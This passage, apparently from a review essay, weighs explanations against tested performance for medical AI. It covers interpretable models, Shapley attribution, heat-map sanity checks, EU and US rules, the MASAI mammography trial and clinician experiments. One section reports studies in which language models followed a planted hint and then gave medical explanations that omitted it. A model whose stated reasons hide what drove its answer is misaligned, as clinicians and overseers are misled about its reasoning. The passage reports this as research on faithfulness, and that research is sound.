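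Rich Caruana had worked on that neural network. Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), he and his colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their new model draws a separate curve for each of 46 features, such as age, to show how it affects the risk of death, then adds up the contributions, along with those of some pairs of features. Doctors can inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chest pain and heart disease, probably for the same reason. Because the contributions are separate, doctors could correct the one for asthma without changing the rest. The model scored about 0.86 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, slightly better than a much more opaque method on the same data.

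The asthma case is persuasive because an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault. Asthmatic patients in the historical records did die less often, so a test on more of those records would have counted that prediction as correct. Quinn and colleagues attribute the error to missing data on how intensively the hospitals had treated each patient.

Still, the case has limits as evidence. The doctors spotted the pattern because they already knew about asthma. They might have accepted a false rule about an unfamiliar blood marker, or taken it for a discovery like the one about creatinine. They also found the pattern during development, when they had time to investigate. The case therefore supports letting developers, regulators and hospital reviewers inspect how a model works, but it is weaker evidence that a doctor on a night shift would notice such a fault from an explanation on her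 screen.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes a stricter view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to building an opaque model and then using a second method to explain it. She argues that if the explanation always matched the model, nobody would need the original model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

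Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. She reports that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and researchers have prepared them carefully, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models fit the same data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Companies have little incentive to look for a simple model, because a rival could copy a short formula.

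Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable methods are. A hospital buying a risk score could then compare them. If the opaque product finds 82% of deteriorating patients and a points score finds 81% with the same number of false alerts, the hospital might decide that one extra percentage point does not justify giving up interpretability. If the gap were ten points, Rudin's rule would allow the opaque product.

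Rudin's argument is much stronger for risk scores than for systems that read images. A mammogram consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone, so there is no short list of features to add up. Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and base their output on the matches. A radiologist can look at the examples but still has to trust the network's measure of similarity.

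### Explaining an opaque model

Most hospitals that want to know why an opaque model gave a particular output have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces afterward. One family of these methods, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the output. In an interview with UW News, Su-In Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gives the hypothetical example of a bank that shows a loan applicant which facts about the applicant influenced its decision.

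Lee and Scott Lundberg popularised a version based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley wanted a fair way to divide a payment among people who had earned it together. In a clinical model, the features take the place of the people and the output takes the place of the payment. The method adds the features in every possible order, records how much each one changes the output when it joins, and takes the average:

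$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is feature *i*'s share, *N* is the full set of *n* features, and *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*. *v(S)* is the model's output when it has only the features in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

In a simplified example, the model assessing the man on the surgical ward uses only two features, his fast pulse (A) and his raised lactate (B). It estimates his risk at 10% with neither, 20% with the fast pulse alone, 14% with the raised lactate alone, and 30% with both.

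| Order | Added by pulse (A) | Added by lactate (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Lactate first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

The shares, 13 and 7, add up to 20 points, the difference between his 30% and the starting 10%. On their own, the two features would add 10 and 4 points, or 14 in total. The remaining 6 arise only when a patient has both features, and the formula splits them equally.

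The doctor could easily misread the 13 as the number of points the model's estimate would fall if the man's pulse returned to normal. The estimate would fall 16 points, from 30% to 14%. The 13 also doesn't mean that a drug to slow his pulse would make him safer, since the pulse may be only a sign of an infection.

Someone also has to decide what replaces the pulse when it is withheld from the model. Software usually substitutes values from other patients, and the shares depend on which patients are used. The number of possible groups of features doubles with each added feature, so a model with 46 features, like the one for pneumonia, has about 70 trillion. Software therefore usually has to estimate the shares or use a shortcut based on the model's structure. Even so, attribution might have revealed the asthma problem in the old neural network, because asthma would have had a negative share.

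For images, the equivalent is a heat map. One way to make one is to cover a small patch of the mammogram, run the image reader again and record how far the cancer score falls, then repeat this across the whole image. Other methods use the network's internal values. The result is a coloured overlay that marks the areas with most influence, but not what about them mattered. A red patch might cover a tumour, a scar and a stitch without showing which of them affected the score. Heat maps also help little with a missed cancer, because the image reader has flagged nothing for the radiologist to look at.

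Explanations that highlight part of an image are more useful when the highlighted area is plainly irrelevant. According to Lee, many models built to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had a claimed accuracy of 99% or more but did much worse on images from other hospitals. An explanation method showed that they relied on text marks in the corners of the X-rays. Testing the models on other hospitals' images was enough to reveal the failure, but the explanation helped to show its cause, which a developer has to know to fix the models.

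A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the man on the ward would have stayed below the alert threshold if his pulse had been normal. Quinn and colleagues note that people often want this kind of explanation, which shows why the model gave one answer and not another. A counterfactual explanation would also suit the woman in the emergency department, who would learn that chest pain would have raised her priority.

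However, many different changes would usually have altered the result, and some, such as being fifteen years younger, are useless to the patient. A counterfactual also describes the model, not the patient's body. For the pneumonia model, an accurate counterfactual would have been that a patient's risk of death would be lower if she had asthma.

Some systems retrieve similar past cases. Software that reads scans might show the five earlier scans that its network rates as most similar to the new one, along with their biopsy results. A radiologist can judge these with skills she already has, and if only two of the five patients had cancer, she gets some idea of how uncertain the diagnosis is. But the network may rate two scans as similar because they came from the same machine. The similar scans also do not show why the network flagged this patient unless it uses past cases to reach its output,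 as Rudin's preferred networks do.

Language models can write out reasons for their advice, but they generate this text in the same way as the advice, so it is not a record of the calculation that produced the advice. Soham Gadgil, who works with Lee, warns that such an explanation can sound plausible and should not be taken at face value, and he recommends checking any sources it gives.

The reasons an AI gives can be useful even if they are not what produced its advice. If a language model recommends a lower dose, giving poor kidney function as the reason and citing a guideline, the doctor can check both the blood result and the guideline. If they support the lower dose, she has a justification she can defend. She needs even less explanation from an AI scribe. In the hypothetical case, the supplier's link from each dose to the recording would let her find an error without knowing how the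 speech recognition works.

Critics of mandatory explanations have evidence that several explanation methods can mislead, and most laws that require explanations do not specify a method.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies to make high-risk systems transparent enough for "deployers", such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of patients. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical features that help to explain an output.

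This does not ban opaque models. Kiseleva and colleagues wrote that the 2021 draft left open what "interpret" means and which measures would satisfy the legislator. The final Act keeps almost the same phrase and does not define it. A manufacturer could argue that a radiologist can interpret a cancer score if she knows how often scores at that level are correct. A stricter regulator might expect a reason for the individual score.

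Article 13 is due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, after the delay in the Digital Omnibus. It may never apply to them in its present form, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a part of the Act where most of the Act's requirements would not bind them directly. In any case, Article 13 creates a duty towards the hospital, not the patient.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the deployer must tell her clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The deployer does not have to explain how the model works internally.

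However, Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Most medical AI counts as high-risk only under a separate rule for medical devices. If an AI system that reads mammograms missed a woman's cancer, she therefore could not use Article 86 to request an explanation.

Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. As the Act is worded, these remain covered even if they are also medical devices. The woman with the wrong record in the emergency department could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, although it might arrive long after she needed it. Like the reporting duty in Article 73, Article 86 depends on the delayed high-risk rules, so it should take practical effect for these uses on 2 December 2027. It applies only where no other EU law already provides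 the same right.

### The right under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is such a law and already applies. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the check worked.

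The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's own data. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might comply by explaining the extent to which different data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation). A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

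The ruling would be valuable to patients if it applied to more of their care. The right to an explanation covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A doctor's decision is not solely automated if she considers a risk score along with her own examination. Having a human make the final decision, the safeguard most people want, therefore usually removes the patient's right to an explanation under this provision.

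The exception is when a human only appears to decide. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, producing a score that a hospital's staff follow almost every time might count as an automated decision, although the court has not ruled on a clinical case. Under the UK's version of the GDPR, the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account, but it does not bind them.

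### American rules for clinicians and hospitals

The United States has no comparable federal right for patients, but it uses explanations to decide which software the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created an exemption for decision-support software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

In its January 2026 update to the guidance on this test, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended patients and required inputs, summarise in plain language how the algorithm works and how they validated it, and show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. Software for emergencies can fail the test because the clinician has no time for a review. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however well its results are explained, because Congress excluded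 it.

A company has to meet the test only to avoid regulation, and it can still sell an opaque product if the FDA authorizes it. This seems a sensible use of explanations, because the government relies on doctors' judgement when they can check the basis for a product's recommendations and examines the product itself otherwise. But the arrangement works only if doctors carry out the review, and a developer can satisfy the test with a page of reasons that they don't have time to read.

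A separate rule, issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) in January 2024, required openness about AI in electronic health records. It revised the decision-support criteria that record systems must meet for ONC certification (ONC, 2024). By that year, nearly all American hospitals had a certified system. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 facts that developers of certified systems had to make available from January 2025 about each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's funding, intended patients, training data, known risks and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to open a plain-language description from within the record system.

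The rule did not require a reason for any individual output. The doctor on the surgical ward could learn from it whether the developer had tested the risk score on patients like hers, but not why this man had triggered an alert.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC's final rule, known as HTI-5, removes these disclosure requirements and the accompanying duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule was published on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC abandoned many of the other cuts it had proposed a year earlier.

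One of ONC's reasons for the proposal was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. It also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Doctors probably did ignore most of the 31 facts. But the developers who reported this also had to pay for compliance, and doctors' engagement may be the wrong measure. A hospital committee that reads the information once, before buying the tool, can act on it for every doctor and patient the tool later affects.

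Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI products themselves, and that ONC may return to the subject in its next rule. Until then, Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises healthcare providers to review their software contracts, since they will have to negotiate for much of what certification used to guarantee. A large hospital group can probably insist on test results for each type of patient. A rural clinic that buys the standard package has much less bargaining power, and its patients may be the least like those in the training data.

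## The case for relying on tested performance instead

Critics of mandatory explanations would also want that rural clinic to see the test results, but they think good results are enough. If a hospital knows how often an AI system is right about patients like its own, and whether those patients do better when doctors use it, they believe explaining each output adds little and may mislead.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

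Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for this in 2019 by comparing AI with ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

London also thinks plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the treatment early because these people developed lung cancer and died more often than the control group.

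Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. A consultant who adjusts a dose for an elderly patient with three illnesses goes beyond what any trial has tested, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be what led her to that dose. London concludes that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a model that is more accurate than she is. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is simpler, some patients will have missed diagnoses or needless tests.

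London also reads the asthma case differently. He thinks the pneumonia model correctly predicted what happened to patients under usual care, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed intensive care, which could not be determined from the data. He would therefore limit each model to the decisions it has been tested for. That rule is sensible, but somebody has to notice that predicting outcomes under usual care is different from deciding who needs intensive care. In the pneumonia research, the doctors noticed because they could read the model's rules. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk would also have exposed the problem, but possibly only after some of them had died.

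The comparison with drugs is weakest on consistency. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital and every year, but an AI product can perform differently after an update or on another scanner. A good trial is therefore less conclusive for software than for a drug, so London wants hospitals to keep auditing a system's accuracy after they start using it.

### Reasons that are not the model's reasons

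In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues opposed making explanations a condition of selling medical AI. They criticised post-hoc explanations, which are generated after the model produces an output and may not give the actual reasons for it. Such explanations give doctors what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Rudin makes much the same criticism but concludes that developers should build interpretable models, while Babic and colleagues would keep the opaque ones and test them better. Babic and one of his co-authors, Cohen, later worked on the study of 943 FDA reports.

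They add that these explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels of a scan may change the explanation completely, and even an expert may be unable to say why. They also doubt that explanations help establish who or what caused an error. Many products combine several opaque models, so an investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations, any of which could be misleading. The hypothetical investigation of the AI scribe supports this doubt, since the investigator found the fault by replaying the recording, without needing an explanation from the software.

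Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy. If a heat map highlights the part of a lung where a doctor can see pneumonia, for example, she will probably feel reassured that the model responded to the pneumonia, but the map cannot show that it did. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that hospitals should instead rely on rigorous validation in many different populations.

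### Testing the heat maps

The best-known technical evidence comes from an experiment on networks that classify ordinary pictures. A network's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they contain everything it has learned. If someone replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so an accurate explanation of its output should change too. Adebayo and colleagues explain this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with the simplest possible model:

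$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Here the explanation is the weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, which show how strongly the output responds to each input, so changing the weights changes the explanation. For real networks, the researchers randomised the weights, both one layer at a time and cumulatively, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing meaningful, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

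According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or the training data. A method can still produce a convincing map if it mostly traces the outlines in an image. On a chest X-ray, such a map would follow the ribs and the heart, and a doctor might mistake it for careful attention to anatomy.

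Later work has narrowed this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps did respond to randomised weights when the method did not modify the network's gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel affects the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a newer kind of image model whose built-in maps change greatly when its weights are randomised. These results show that some heat maps do depend on the model, but passing a randomisation test shows only that, which is a low bar for use in a clinic.

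Another way to test a heat map is to check whether it finds the disease. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays with a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human results. Results in breast screening are no better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review from May 2026, cites a benchmark in which the hottest point on Grad-CAM's map fell inside the lesion 41% of the time. Of the 14 studies in the review, five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none measured their effect on radiologists.

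A map that misses the tumour may still show correctly what the model relied on. If the model flagged a scan because of a scar, an accurate map should highlight the scar. A poor score for locating tumours can therefore mean that the map is wrong or that the model is using the wrong evidence, and a doctor looking at a single scan cannot tell which.

Some newer models avoid the problem because they need no second method to explain their results. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that assesses a chest X-ray patch by patch, so the map comes directly from the calculation. On ten findings, the network scored 0.907, where 1 is perfect, against 0.908 for a comparable opaque network. Across all 14 findings the gap was a little wider, and the patch-based network detected 76.3% of positive cases, compared with 79.8% for the opaque one. This result somewhat strengthens Rudin's argument for images,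 where it looked weakest, but one network tested on one kind of X-ray is not enough to settle it.

### Language models' stated reasons

Researchers can test a language model's stated reason by removing it from the question and asking again. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the model cited both. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed, with a share of 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones.

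Bolla and colleagues' test cannot confirm their suspicion that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a raised blood marker of heart damage. A cardiologist could honestly cite all three and would still diagnose a heart attack if any one were missing, so the test would count all three as irrelevant. Such overlap is probably more common in easy questions, and the models scored lowest on those. An unsure model may also change its answer after any edit, which the test counts in its favour. The researchers say they measured how outputs respond to changes, not how the models work inside.

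Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 questions. Removing a single step of the stated reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time, but this result has the same weakness. In another experiment, whose results are harder to dismiss, they added a line to each question saying that a wrong option was correct. The models answered 86% to 92% of questions correctly without the hint, but chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases with it. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

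In those cases, the explanation often omitted what had determined the answer. If a doctor tells a language model that she suspects pneumonia, the model could likewise agree and list medical reasons without mentioning her remark, and she could take its answer for an independent opinion. Her remark might have less effect than a flat statement of the correct answer, but she could not judge its effect from the explanation.

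Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a question could steer a model without appearing in its explanation. Afolabi and colleagues tried one such feature, putting the correct answer in the same position in every example, but it had almost no effect. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a faithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes a firm position in its title but cites a rebuttal arguing that written reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the testing of clinical reasoning, and notes that Afolabi's team used only multiple-choice questions. Companies have since released newer models. Still, the results with hints support Gadgil's warning about taking such explanations at face value.

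Requiring models to write out their reasoning may also make them less accurate. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks and found that step-by-step reasoning systematically lowered accuracy, with the largest losses in weaker models.

### The MASAI trial

The critics would start with a product's purpose. London wants developers to test the product on data from several different settings, find the conditions in which it stops being accurate, and compare it with ordinary care in trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Babic and colleagues would require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices, involving the people who will use them.

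MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, comes closest to this standard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. In an earlier analysis, AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings.

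The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
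| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly succeeded. The range includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance, but ecancer reports it as an effect of AI.

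The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not by itself show that women benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% because screening found 76 more cancers. Some of those extra cancers would presumably have become dangerous later, but others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, considers a benefit more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Two years of follow-up is too short to settle this, and the trial did not show whether fewer women died.

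Even so, this is much better evidence than almost any other AI product has. It shows that researchers can measure what radiologists and software achieve together without first explaining the software. The radiologists saw the AI's marks on the scans, and the trial did not test the marks separately, so it does not show that explanations are useless.

### What a good average can hide

Supporters of explanations reply that a trial covers only the conditions it tested. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, at four sites in a single country. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity. Results also depend on how a hospital uses the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, reports that cancer detection rose by 29% in MASAI and by about 14%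 in a Korean study where one radiologist read each scan. In a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, the increase was only 4%. The review calculates a combined figure but advises readers not to use it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

Software also changes faster than researchers can follow patients. MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old Norwegian screening examinations. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7.

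Of the 200 interval cancers, 90 received the highest score from the old version and 89 from the new one. But 23 cancers gained the highest score and 24 lost it, so the update changed the result for almost a quarter of these women. The new version also gave its highest score to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 774 for the old version. The new version is probably better overall, but Larsen and colleagues tested only the software, so their results don't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

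Software can also perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. Suppose an image reader finds 92% of cancers in most women but only 60% in a group that accounts for one in twenty cancers. Its overall sensitivity is still 90.4%. Shortcuts cause the same problem. The model that had learned to recognise chest drains would have scored misleadingly well on a test set full of treated patients.

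Critics propose testing the AI on each hospital's own patients and reporting the results by subgroup. They are right, but this is hard to do because a single clinic sees few cancers. At MASAI's cancer rate, a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would see about 40. If the AI found 32 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%. A subgroup with one in twenty of the cancers would have only two. A single clinic can detect a gross failure, such as software that cannot read images from its scanner, but only pooled results from many hospitals can show whether the AI works less well for a particular group of women.

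Trials are also slow and expensive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the difference in cancer detection was not yet statistically significant in MASAI's analysis of 80,033 women. A regulator could not reasonably demand another trial of that size for every update. It could require one for a new use with serious consequences, then have the manufacturer test each later version on a fixed set of past scans, as the Norwegian researchers did. The manufacturer would start a new trial only if the results changed substantially.

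### Where the two sides agree

Neither side wants to abolish explanations. Ghassemi thinks developers and hospitals should use them to audit systems and find flaws, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her talk. For example, explanations showed that the COVID-19 models were relying on text marks. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations and investigate a pattern, so an occasional bad one does much less harm than it would when a doctor is deciding about one patient.

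Babic and colleagues also accept that some decisions need an interpretable model, such as when software decides which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would give up some accuracy there because people who lose out need to know the rules in advance. Since Rudin would allow an opaque model that is clearly more accurate, the remaining dispute is mostly about diagnosis and treatment, and about how much more accurate an opaque model must be to justify using it.

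Information that helps a doctor decide how far to rely on an output also has broad support. *From principles to practice*, a framework from October 2026, recommends showing error patterns, results for different groups of patients, missing data and uncertainty. For language models, it recommends links to identifiable sources over a persuasive narrative. The AI scribe example applies the same idea by linking each dose to the recording.

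Above all, both sides need companies to disclose how they tested their products. A doctor needs the results to judge whether a risk score suits her patient, and a hospital that prefers to rely on performance has no other evidence. Once ONC's disclosure rule ends, an American hospital could have neither an explanation nor a test result. Lunde found few evaluations of patient outcomes, so for many products there may be no such result to disclose.

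## Whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

Supporters of explanations expect clinicians who see the software's reasons to reject wrong outputs more often than clinicians who see only the outputs. Critics expect no improvement, or fear that a plausible explanation will make clinicians more likely to accept an error. Researchers can test these predictions by deliberately giving clinicians wrong outputs, with explanations for some and without them for others.

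Many experiments report overall accuracy, which cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. Suppose an AI system advises doctors about 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. For simplicity, assume that a doctor who rejects correct advice always makes the wrong decision, and one who rejects wrong advice always makes the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
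|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 900) | 720 | 810 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 100) | 50 | 30 |
| Right decisions in total | 770 | 840 |
| Patients whose doctor followed wrong advice | 50 | 70 |

With explanations, the doctors make 70 more right decisions overall, because they follow the AI more readily and it is usually right. But they also follow wrong advice for 20 more patients. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it could not call the explanations a safeguard against the AI's errors. At these rates, explanations do more harm than good if the AI is wrong about more than a third of patients, as it might be for a group poorly represented in its training data or after a bad update.

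Some studies include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the researchers acknowledge that they used only cases in which the advice was correct. Participants could therefore have scored perfectly by always agreeing with it.

### Deliberately biased software

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did test wrong advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was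 the cause. According to MDedge, they assessed each disease separately, and accuracy was the share of these assessments that were correct.

The clinicians assessed two vignettes without AI and then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model with a deliberate, systematic bias made the rest. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

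| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more damage than the standard model did good. Explanations reduced the damage by 2.3 points, though the plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study suggests that explanations are a weak defence against wrong predictions, since even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the damage, but it does not prove that they are useless.

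These explanations should have been unusually helpful, because they showed what was wrong with the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. As with the COVID-19 models, an auditor with many of these images might have spotted the flaw, but each clinician saw at most three cases from the biased model. Jabbour thinks researchers need better ways to communicate a model's reasons to clinicians. Supporters of explanations can also fairly say that this experiment tested only one kind.

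### Two ways to explain a chest X-ray

A team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. The team showed 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each, along with advice from an invented AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. The second format resembles what a radiologist might see from the networks that Rudin prefers, but three radiologists prepared all the explanations in this experiment without using a model.

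When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples. The difference for wrong advice could easily be due to chance, and the team warns that it may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a real difference. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either format was better than none.

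Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The team interprets this as a sign that the physicians relied on the advice without verifying it. That would explain why boxes helped when the advice was correct, but the habit would be dangerous if the software started to fail.

The invented tool also displayed a confidence level between 65% and 94%. The team chose this figure at random, so it held no information about whether the advice was right. Even so, when the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the displayed confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. Hospitals therefore have to check confidence levels before displaying them, because doctors may respond to the number even if it is meaningless. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that explanations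 and statements of uncertainty had both good and bad effects in the studies it covered.

### Reasons and sources from language models

A written explanation may be easier to check than a box or a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or to see one of three outputs from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was highest among the radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning, 12.2 points higher than among those without AI and 7.2 points higher than among those who saw the plain diagnosis.

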